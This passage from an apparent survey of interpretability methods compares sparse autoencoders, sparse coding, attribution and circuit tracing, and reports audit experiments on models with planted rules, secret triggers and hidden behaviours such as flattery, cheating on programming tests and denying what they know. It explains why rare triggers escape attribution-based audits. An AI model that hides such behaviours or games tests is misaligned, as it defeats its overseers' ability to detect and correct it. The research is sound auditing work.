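In the earlier example, the activation is $(1, 1)$ and the directions are horizontal, vertical and diagonal. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.25$, the first iteration of ISTA gives 0.45 units of horizontal, 0.45 of vertical and 0.66 of diagonal. Later iterations shift weight to the diagonal until the code contains 1.31 units of it and nothing else. ISTA needs about 60 iterations to reduce the other two entries to zero, and the momentum in FISTA speeds this up. The final amount is 1.31 rather than 1.41 because the penalty also shrinks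 the entries that belong in the code.

FISTA has no trained parameters, only the dictionary and $\lambda$. Every entry can change in every iteration, and one that has dropped to zero can become nonzero again, so early mistakes can be corrected. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives 100 to 300 iterations as typical.

### Encoders and solvers on small problems

O'Neill and colleagues tested their theorem about SAE encoders on artificial 8-dimensional activations, each built from 3 of 16 concepts. They compared an ordinary SAE, an encoder with an extra hidden layer, sparse coding, and inference-time optimization, which keeps the SAE's dictionary but solves for each code separately. They ran three versions of the test, giving the methods a different amount of the ground truth in each.

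In the first version, the two encoders trained directly on the true codes. The widest multilayer encoder scored about 0.1 higher in MCC than the SAE's encoder. The gap grew slightly in a larger problem with 1,000 concepts, 200 dimensions and 20 active concepts, so it wasn't limited to tiny dictionaries.

In the second experiment, the methods received the true dictionary and had to find the codes. The multilayer encoders scored nearly 10% above the SAE's encoder, and inference-time optimization scored highest.

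The third version is closest to real use because the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes. Sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the other three methods, whose scores were close. Inference-time optimization had been the best method with the true dictionary, but with a dictionary learned by an SAE, it did only about as well as the SAE's own encoder.

Sparse coding reached its higher score with about as much total computation as a multilayer encoder with 256 hidden units. Its computation is more of a problem after training. By the paper's operation counts, one iteration of inference-time optimization on activations the size of GPT-2's takes about as much computation as a complete pass through the SAE, so 100 iterations take about 100 times as much for every token.

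O'Neill and colleagues also tried three of these methods on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They trained each on 406 million tokens of web text, with a dictionary of 16,896 entries. GPT-2's true features are unknown, so they scored how well a language model could explain the entries. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each entry from the tokens that activated it most, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the entry. The median score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for the multilayer encoder and around 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding.

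The best method on real activations was still an amortized one, but with a stronger encoder. O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimized their sparse coding for this scale, and it reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately than the SAE did. The result is evidence against the worry that stronger encoders produce uninterpretable concepts. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 uses these concepts, because a dictionary entry can be easy to explain without playing any part in the model's computation.

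### Combinations missing from training

An amortized encoder can learn which concepts usually appear together and rely on that. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests for this by withholding some combinations of concepts from training. In the training data, the first concept appears only with partners from the first half of the list, and concepts from the second half appear only without it. In the test data, the first concept appears only with partners from the second half, so every concept is familiar and only the combinations are new. The paper measures MCC and also trains a simple classifier on each method's codes to detect whether the first concept's strength is above 0.5.

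The earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart shows how this can make a linear probe fail. Suppose the training data contains concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The directions sum to zero, so a linear readout that gives 1 for concept 1 and 0 for concept 2 must give −1 for concept 3. This does no harm in training, where the output is negative only when concept 1 is absent. But when concepts 1 and 3 appear together, the probe outputs the strength of concept 1 minus the strength of concept 3. If those strengths are 0.9 and 0.6, the output is 0.3, and the probe misses concept 1 even though it is clearly present.

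If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the cases above 0.5, although it made no mistakes on the training combinations. It produces no false positives on the new pair. Under somewhat more general assumptions about the angles, the paper proves that all of a perfect linear classifier's errors on the new pair are misses. A sparse-coding solver with the true dictionary avoids these misses, because only one code with at most two active concepts fits the activation.

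The larger experiments use up to 10,000 concepts, usually with 10 active at once. They compare four kinds of SAE, FISTA using the true dictionary, and a form of sparse coding that learns its own dictionary by alternating between solving for codes with FISTA and updating the directions. The table gives MCC on familiar combinations.

| Experiment | FISTA, true dictionary | Sparse coding, learned dictionary | SAEs |
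|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 200 concepts, with more and more activation dimensions | jumps to nearly 1 | follows, but needs more dimensions | level off at 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 100 concepts, with 100 to 100,000 training activations | unaffected | rises from 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 activations | most level off around 0.35 to 0.45 |
| Up to 10,000 concepts | at least 0.95 throughout | falls to about 0.3 | about as low as sparse coding at 5,000 concepts |

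With the true dictionary, FISTA also did well on the withheld combinations. On these, its lowest MCC was 0.83, compared with 0.95 on familiar combinations, and the classifier was right about 97% of the time. At every size, the activations therefore contained the information needed to identify the concepts.

The SAEs still performed poorly with more training data, and one variety, JumpReLU, got worse, with its score falling from about 0.45 to below 0.1. Sparse coding learned a good dictionary of 100 concepts from only 1,000 activations, and its codes gave 88% accuracy on the new combinations. A linear probe on the raw activations reached 68%, and the SAEs did worse than the probe.

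But sparse coding's advantage depended on learning the dictionary well, which it could no longer do as the number of concepts grew. At 10,000 concepts, it scored about equally low on familiar and new combinations, which suggests that it failed because its dictionary was wrong, not because the combinations were unfamiliar.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

To test whether the encoder or the dictionary was the main problem, the researchers froze the dictionaries of trained SAEs and changed only how they computed the codes. They encoded the same activations with the SAE's encoder, with FISTA starting from zero, and with FISTA starting from the encoder's output. If the encoder were the main problem, FISTA should have found much better codes.

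It barely helped. All three generally scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding that learned its own dictionary scored about 0.75 to 0.95 on problems small enough for it to work. Starting FISTA from the encoder's answer made no difference after 100 iterations, as expected for a convex problem. The researchers also tried values of $\lambda$ across three orders of magnitude, in case their original choice had limited the solver. At 5,000 concepts, the best setting raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, still far below the score of FISTA with the true dictionary.

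Most of this is due to the dictionaries. At 5,000 concepts, the average cosine similarity between a learned direction and its true counterpart was only about 0.2 to 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. The directions had the right lengths, and rescaling them changed nothing. A solver given these directions finds the best description of the activation in terms of the wrong concepts. This can lower $J$ enough to close the amortization gap completely without bringing the code any closer to the true one.

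O'Neill and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, shows that a one-pass encoder will get some codes wrong even when the dictionary is right. Both results can hold because a badly wrong dictionary causes errors that mask the encoder's, so correcting the encoder achieves little until the dictionary is fixed. This explanation also fits O'Neill and colleagues' own experiments, in which inference-time optimization helped with the true dictionary but not with the learned one.

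TopK SAEs gave intermediate results. With 100 concepts, their learned directions had an average similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA using this dictionary scored about 0.87 on withheld combinations. But only about half of the concepts that the TopK encoder marked as active were active. The paper is inconsistent about larger problems. According to the text, the TopK dictionary's advantage vanishes at scale, but one figure caption gives a similarity above 0.9 at every size.

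A stronger encoder would not necessarily fix the problem with new combinations. In a test with three concepts, the researchers gave an SAE's encoder an extra layer of 256 units. The encoder then recovered the combinations it had seen in training almost perfectly, but it assigned every activation from the new pair of concepts to those same combinations. The extra layer reduced the amortization gap on the training cases but left a large generalization error.

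The swap experiment also can't rule out the encoder as a cause of the bad dictionary, because the encoder and dictionary were trained together before the swap. O'Neill and colleagues found some evidence that the encoder is a cause. In the version of their test where the methods had to learn everything, sparse coding and the multilayer encoder both learned dictionaries about 10% closer to the true dictionary than the SAE's.

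Per-instance optimization may be more useful during training than after it. Sparse coding that started from a TopK SAE's dictionary of 100 concepts improved from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds of dictionary updates, while a random start took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. The amortized method gets close to a good dictionary with little compute, and the solver then corrects the directions. At 5,000 concepts or more, though, neither starting point led to a good dictionary.

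### Tests on real activations

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* also compares the methods on two language models, where nobody knows the true dictionary. The researchers trained classifiers on the codes for eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a review. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with 16,384 dictionary entries, the average accuracies were:

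| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding with its own learned dictionary | 95.79% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% |
| TopK SAE | 94.63% |

Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the raw activations on six, but it gave fewer than two more correct answers per 1,000 than the raw activations did. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, sparse coding scored 92.38%, while the SAE and the raw activations both scored 92.21%.

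These tests do not include new combinations of concepts. The training and test texts for each task come from the same source, and no public benchmark holds out combinations of concepts from training in natural text. High accuracy on a single label also does not show that a method has found the right concepts. In the artificial data with 10,000 concepts, the linear probe's MCC was only 0.07, yet its output for the target concept separated positive from negative cases well.

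A larger comparison had already cast doubt on the value of SAE codes for classification. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks and trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2B. Some probes used the raw activations and others used up to 128 entries of an SAE code. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best probe, as a practitioner might, once with the SAE probes included and once without them. They then compared the two selected probes on test data.

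Adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance when data was plentiful. They didn't help on average when data was scarce or the classes were unbalanced, and they did no better than ordinary probes when some labels were wrong. Overall, SAE probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of the tasks. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token and the ordinary probes only the last one, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

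An SAE entry can miss cases that its description covers. In one task, the most useful entry for detecting the phrase "living room" was described as "mentions of living rooms". On English text its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing, because the entry did not respond to the French phrase. An auditor who relied on the description and tested only in English would not have noticed.

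*Stop Probing, Start Coding* presents such failures as a predictable result of replacing a solver with an amortized encoder. Its swap experiment suggests the dictionary is at least as likely a cause. Kantamneni and colleagues used the SAE's own encoder throughout, so their results don't show whether the encoder or the dictionary is responsible. The network may also represent the English phrase separately, in which case the dictionary entry is accurate and only its description is too broad.

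Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE entries can be convenient for inspecting data. One entry led them to suspect that a standard grammar dataset contained many wrong labels. When three language models voted on the labels for a sample, the results differed from the dataset's labels in 25% of cases. An ordinary probe could find the same problem, but on the mislabeled examples the SAE entry matched the corrected labels more often than the probe did. They caution that classification is only a proxy for interpretability, and that even the network's true concepts might improve probes only slightly.

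One can also measure the amortization gap on real activations by comparing the encoder with a solver that uses the same learned dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in its sparsely connected design, the two agreed on about 82% of the active entries. The solver lowered the relative reconstruction error by 0.024, mainly by finding better values for the entries it chose.

### Putting a solver inside the autoencoder

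Some SAEs use a few steps of search in place of the one-pass encoder. In matching pursuit, each step picks the dictionary direction that best matches what remains of the activation, then subtracts that direction's contribution. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts this with TopK, which chooses all the entries at once and so can't choose each one based on what the others have already explained. The matching pursuit design, MP-SAE, trains the dictionary through the search steps, so it is semi-amortized.

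In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested MP-SAE on 20 artificial concepts arranged as a tree. Three of the 11 parent concepts had three children each. Two ordinary SAEs tended to merge child concepts with their parents. A third SAE, designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure as long as concepts on the same level didn't overlap too much. On four vision models, it also reconstructed activations more accurately than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active entries.

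Costa and colleagues chose this data because its structure suits matching pursuit, and they don't present MP-SAE as a generally superior design. Matching pursuit is also greedy, so MP-SAE never revises a choice it has made. If an activation contains 1 unit of one concept and 0.8 of another, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the first step assigns 1.4 units to the first concept because the two directions overlap. The next step then finds only 0.6 units of the second. FISTA would correct both amounts over later iterations, apart from the usual shrinkage.

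Changing the objective can also help, even with an amortized encoder. Mencattini and colleagues added a term that rewards consistent codes for neighbouring image patches. This improved recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 artificial settings, all of which had the kind of spatial structure the term assumes.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

When the true features are unknown, researchers can still check whether an SAE learns the same dictionary twice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When SAEs with about 131,000 entries were trained on Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries were shared between runs. TopK SAEs depended more on the starting weights than ReLU SAEs did.

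An entry that doesn't reappear in other runs may still be meaningful. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that each entry had a close match in about 75% of the other runs on average, though most entries recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. This average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, perhaps because the models, dictionary sizes and SAE settings differed.

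The unstable entries mattered much less to the model's predictions. Removing them had little effect, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones because the unstable ones were used less often. Many responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Yet as a group they occupied a similar region of activation space in every run, which suggests that the SAEs found the same region but divided it differently. In artificial data built to have this property, SAEs recovered the region but not the individual concepts within it.

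The unstable entries may still matter despite their small average effect on predictions, because a concept that is important only in rare situations would also have a small average effect. These entries were active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders using the same dictionary can reconstruct activations equally well while marking different concepts as active. It attributes SAE instability partly to weak encoders, but also to overly similar dictionary entries and to the requirement that coefficients be nonnegative, which leads an SAE to learn separate entries for a direction and its opposite. Its modified SAEs were more stable and reconstructed activations more accurately.

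Stability between runs can also be misleading. Archetypal SAEs, which build their dictionaries from points in the data, had appeared much more consistent between runs. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this to both runs starting from the same cluster centres, which made their dictionaries alike before training began. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B with a different training method. Even this agreement shows only that training reliably produces the same dictionary, which could still be wrong.

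## Experiments on models with planted rules

Tests on artificial activations can show whether a tool recovers the right concepts, but not whether it explains a decision correctly. Testing an explanation requires a model whose decision rule is already known, and one way to get one is to train the rule into it. For example, a researcher could fine-tune a language model to recommend a car if and only if the car is second-hand. A correct explanation of a recommendation would then cite the fact that the car is second-hand, rather than its price.

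When a model has no planted rule, researchers usually compare a tool's explanations with those of human experts, which are less reliable than a planted rule. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a component that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous token. In 150 new texts, the component attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. They also found evidence that the AI agent they were testing had memorized the published answer for at least one task.

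In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-2B. Each copy answers a yes-or-no question about buying a car, choosing a film or judging whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten labelled fields, such as brand, price and condition, and the rule is a decision tree that tests one to four of them. A tree that tests two fields might approve used cars under \$20,000 and new ones under \$50,000.

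They discarded any copy that failed to reach 95% accuracy on new cases. They also changed each field's value 10,000 times to check which fields affected the output. Without these checks, a tool could correctly describe a model's behavior and still lose marks because the model had never learned its planted rule.

### Gradient attribution

Gradient attribution uses derivatives to estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Suppose a model's score for "yes" depends on two inputs:

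$$f(a, b) = 3a + ab.$$

At $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the score is 5. The derivative is $3 + b = 5$ for $a$ and $a = 1$ for $b$. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives contributions of 5 and 2. These are correct, since setting $a$ to zero lowers the score by 5 and setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 2. At $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, the derivative for $b$ is zero, because $b$ has no effect when $a$ is zero. The contributions therefore apply only to the input where they were computed.

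Derivatives can mislead when either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. If $f(a, b) = \min(1, a + b)$ and both inputs are 1, both derivatives are zero, even though removing both inputs would lower the output from 1 to 0. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives a milder example. Removing one of two redundant cues might lower the log-odds of an answer from 4.5 to 2.8, but lower its probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. In Delaunay's tests, attribution based on log-odds was better at recovering rules that either of two cues could satisfy, but worse at recovering rules that required both.

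Zhong and colleagues differentiate the gap between a language model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" with respect to each token, then add up the sizes of the derivatives in each field. Although this is a per-instance method, it takes little compute because one forward pass and one backward pass give the derivative for every token. The tool also needs no training. Its errors come from treating the network as linear near the input.

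### Relevance patching

Activation patching measures the effect of a component directly. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and records how the output changes. This takes a separate run for each component, so researchers often use an approximation called attribution patching:

$$\hat{c}(n) = (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}.$$

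Here $n$ is the component's activation and $L$ measures the output. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all components, but the estimates can be very poor. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested them on GPT-2 Large, using sentences in which one person gives something to another. For the outputs of the MLP blocks, the parts of the network that process each token separately, the estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of activation patching.

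Relevance patching (RelP) keeps attribution patching's formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from a method that passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the components so that the total stays the same. Suppose a component has activation $h = 3$, and the network multiplies it by itself to get 9. Setting $h$ to zero would lower the output by 9. The gradient is $2h = 6$, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 18, because it counts the product twice, once for each factor. RelP halves the gradient at such a multiplication and correctly predicts 9.

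Other rules treat attention weights and normalization factors as constants. With these changes, the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956 with the same amount of computation. The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention layers. Researchers also have to choose suitable rules for each kind of network. Zhong and colleagues use the same modified backward pass to score the tokens of an input.

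### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing combines an amortized step with a per-instance one. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues first train a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks from a few active features. They describe the substantial compute needed to train it as amortized over later uses. They then build a separate attribution graph for each prompt.

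1. Run the model and record which transcoder features are active.
2. Add an error term wherever the transcoder fails to reproduce an MLP block's output, so that the total matches the original model.
3. Hold the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed, which makes the direct effects between features linear.
4. Calculate each feature's effect on another by multiplying its activation by the weight connecting them.
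5. Remove the parts that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes while reducing the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

The error terms can reveal where the amortized step has failed. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show why the model refused. They suggest the prompt was too unlike typical text for the transcoder to handle. But small error terms don't guarantee a correct explanation, because the transcoder may reproduce an output through a different computation from the model's.

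Other omissions are harder to notice. Because the graph takes attention patterns as given, it can't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another. When a model correctly chose 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that the model copied the letter next to the right answer. The graph also leaves out inactive features, even if suppressing one of them caused the model's behavior.

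The trained step may not always be necessary, though the evidence is mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that researchers can find small circuits made of ordinary neurons, and *ADAG* (2026) describes these as about as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 SAE features accounted for most of a small model's performance on a grammar task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

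### How the methods performed

For each fine-tuned model, Zhong and colleagues gave an AI agent ten random inputs with the model's decisions, and usually one tool's output on those inputs. GPT-5.1 used this information to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to the remaining 90 inputs. The score was how often GPT-4.1's answers matched the fine-tuned model's.

They also controlled how well the models explained themselves. One third learned to give the true rule as their reason, one third learned to give a false rule based on unrelated fields, and the rest weren't trained to explain themselves. The agent could get an explanation by starting the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model continue. If a tool helps only when the model would have explained itself anyway, there is little reason to look inside the model.

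The table shows average accuracy in percent. The logit lens applies the model's final output layer to earlier activations to see which words score highest.

| Information added to the ten examples | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
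| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models' explanations were missing or false, the two gradient-based methods improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement, and circuit tracing scored about 2 points below the examples alone in two of the three settings. When the models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, asking them worked best.

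The gains are small relative to the uncertainty. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, so the interval for ordinary gradients overlaps the one for the examples alone. But all methods used the same models and examples, so the differences between them may be more certain than the separate intervals suggest.

Some of the gain could also have come from better reasoning about the ten examples. Zhong and colleagues tested a program that generated 200,000 candidate decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the examples, and combined the votes of the rest. It had no access to the model's internals, yet it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings, about as well as gradient attribution. However, its design used the fact that the rule was a tree, which gave it an advantage. Relevance patching beat the program in all three settings, but by only 0.2 points when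 the explanations were false.

Attribution helped more with finding the relevant fields than with predicting decisions. For models with no trained explanation, Zhong and colleagues used an F1 score, which combines the share of named fields that were correct with the share of correct fields that were named. Relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. Agents predicted the decisions of trees with four fields correctly only 60.8% of the time with relevance patching, compared with 57.2% without it. Such a tree has 16 possible endpoints, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them.

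### Which fields are present and which ones matter

Zhong and colleagues then asked why only the gradient-based methods helped. For 80 car-buying models, they used each tool's output to score the importance of the five fields that have two possible values. They measured how much of the variation in these scores they could explain by which field was being scored, then how much more by adding the field's value, and finally by adding whether the field was part of the rule.

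| Method | Which field | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Relevance patching gave colour an average score of 10.0 when the rule used it and 1.8 when it didn't. The SAE method scored each field by how many descriptions of the SAE's most distinctive features mentioned it. Car condition averaged 123 mentions when it was in the rule and 110 when it wasn't, while colour had none either way. These counts would make condition look more important than colour whatever the rule was.

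A model has to represent a car's condition to process the input, even if the condition doesn't affect its decision. Gradients measure the effect on the decision, whereas a list of active concepts shows only what the model has represented. The results therefore don't show that per-instance methods are better than amortized ones, especially since the logit lens, which requires no trained dictionary, also failed.

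### Why the SAEs did not help

The SAEs were trained on the original Gemma model, not the fine-tuned copies, so they may have lacked features for what the copies learned. Zhong and colleagues tested a related possibility, that fine-tuning had disrupted the original concepts. They mixed general text into the fine-tuning data for some models, but this made little difference. On rules with up to three fields, agents using SAE features scored 80.1% when the mixture included web text, compared with 78.4% for the examples alone. With instruction data, they scored 82.5%, compared with 83.0%. A more direct test would be to train SAEs on the fine-tuned models.

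SAEs trained on a model can still work after the model is fine-tuned. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Publicly available SAEs and the logit lens both consistently helped an AI auditor guess the secrets, but writing the start of the model's answer for it worked better. Similarly, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) reports that an SAE feature for "smile" was strongly active while a model gave hints about that word without saying it. A secret word is a concept the model represents, so a tool that lists active concepts can find it. In the car-buying models, every input mentions all ten fields, so such a list doesn't show which fields are important.

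This doesn't explain why the SAE features ranked by gradient failed, because that ranking is supposed to measure influence on the decision. Poor labels are a more likely cause. In one example, the rule was to approve used cars, and relevance patching ranked condition first. The SAE features with the largest influence in the last layer had labels such as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions", and one had no description at all. GPT-5.1 couldn't have connected these to a car's condition. Selecting features with car-related labels didn't help much, perhaps because it brought back the problem of concepts that are present but irrelevant.

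Circuit tracing also measures influence, so its failure needs another explanation. The method holds attention patterns fixed, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, since relevance patching also treats attention weights as constants. The amount of output may have been a problem. Zhong and colleagues had to cut the graphs to about 200,000 tokens to fit them into GPT-5.1's input, whereas relevance patching produced a short list of scores. They recommend developing more usable ways to present circuit-tracing results.

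An AI agent, Claude Code, also spent about 25 hours looking for a better method. It started by combining gradient attribution with the model's own explanations, and soon replaced the ordinary gradients with relevance patching. It tested 78 versions at a cost of about \$600. Many of the versions it rejected used SAE features, attention weights or other internal information. The final version improved on relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points.

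### Small rules and rare triggers

Zhong and colleagues argue that these experiments are easier than a real audit because the models are small, the fields have clear names and the rules are simple, so tools that fail in them are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This argument is reasonable for methods that measure influence but weaker for SAEs, because a dangerous concept in a real model might be active only occasionally, in which case its presence would be informative. The positive results may not carry over either. Real decisions can depend on factors that have no named field, and a gain of a few points on a two-billion-parameter model might not hold in a much larger one.

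The planted rules are also balanced, with each answer correct for 40% to 60% of inputs. The experiments therefore didn't test rules that apply only in rare circumstances, which an auditor might care about most. Suppose a model approves requests according to the evidence $x$, except that a secret phrase makes approval much more likely. Let $t$ be 1 if the phrase is present and 0 otherwise, and compare this model with an honest one:

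$$f(x, t) = x + 10\max(0,\, t - 0.5), \qquad g(x, t) = x.$$

When $t = 0$, both models output $x$, and their derivatives are 1 with respect to $x$ and 0 with respect to $t$. They differ only when $t = 1$, where $f$ outputs $x + 5$. If no sampled input contains the phrase, gradient attribution gives identical results for the two models, however many inputs are sampled. Relevance patching and circuit tracing don't help, because the part of $f$ that responds to the phrase is inactive on all of these inputs. In a language model, an absent phrase has no tokens for a method to score.

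If one request in 1,000 contains the phrase, ten random requests have a 99% chance of missing it. The attribution results could be accurate for all ten and still give a false impression of the model. Better attribution can't fix this, because the sample has no request that contains the phrase.

An auditor could look for the trigger in the model's weights instead, since $f$ contains the 10 whether or not the phrase appears. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders provide prompt-independent connections between features, but the researchers found most of these connections hard to interpret. The other option is to search for inputs that contain the trigger.

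### Auditing hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted broader behaviours in 56 versions of a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator could chat with the model and use one additional tool, then made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

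With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second AI model to write varied texts for the target to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. SAEs and the logit lens provided little benefit overall. On the versions most resistant to confessing, tools that used the model's internals lowered success by nearly 4 points on average.

SAEs did help with some behaviours. In one set of models that were skeptical of AI regulation, SAEs raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, because features about regulation led it to ask about AI policy. But for a model that cheated on programming tests, the investigator still failed to guess the behaviour, even though the SAE showed features for competitive programming.

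In one case, the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle (a model trained to describe activations in words) all used 50 general prompts, and none of them helped. Another tool had the target model write the user's side of conversations. Some of the users it wrote claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could also apply attribution to these prompts, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not include gradient attribution or relevance patching in their comparison.

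## Experiments on trained readers of activations

An SAE returns a list of dictionary entries and an attribution method returns a list of scores, which a person or an AI agent still has to interpret. A newer kind of tool is a language model trained to read activations and describe them in words. Its training amortizes the whole step from activation to explanation, so it can explain each new activation without a new optimization. Its wrong explanations are usually still fluent and plausible.

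### Earlier learned explainers

Researchers trained models to explain other models before they applied the idea to activations. In 2021, Jethani and colleagues introduced FastSHAP, which trains a network to estimate Shapley values. The Shapley value of an input feature is a weighted average of how much a model's output changes when the feature is added to each possible combination of the others. With 20 features, there are more than 500,000 such combinations for each feature. After training on many inputs, the network estimates all the values for a new input in one pass.

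*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani et al., 2021) showed that some learned explainers can encode the prediction instead of explaining it. These methods train a selector network and a predictor network together. The selector picks the few input features that supposedly matter, and the predictor has to reproduce the original model's output from those features alone.

Suppose the original model recognizes handwritten digits. The selector could identify the digit itself, then pick a blank pixel in one corner for a 3 and in another for a 7. The predictor would learn this code and score almost perfectly, although the chosen pixel does not explain why the model classified the image as a 3. The paper's remedy is to train the predictor separately on randomly chosen features, so that no shared code can develop.

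### How an activation oracle works

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models to answer questions about the originals' activations. Using such an oracle takes four steps.

1. Run the target model on a text and record its activations at one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as whether the text is positive.
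3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

If $h_i$ is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and $v_i$ is the recorded one, the third step computes

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

Rescaling the recorded activation to the same length as the oracle's own activations lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two models' activations, without separate tuning.

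The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions that the target model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that produced the activations, a task that needs no labels. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

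Karvonen and colleagues then applied the oracles to fine-tuned models whose activations were not in the oracles' training data. They used the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues, including 20 that hint at a hidden word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the models' internals. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Methods that only prompt the model did better on one of the three kinds of secret.

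Another test used models fine-tuned on facts about 100 fictional people. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, the oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions about that person correctly, while untrained copies managed about 5%. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and rarely express doubt because they weren't trained to.

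### Natural language autoencoders

To train an oracle to answer questions, researchers need questions with known answers, which limits the training to facts they can check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by using two models. A verbalizer writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training both models minimizes

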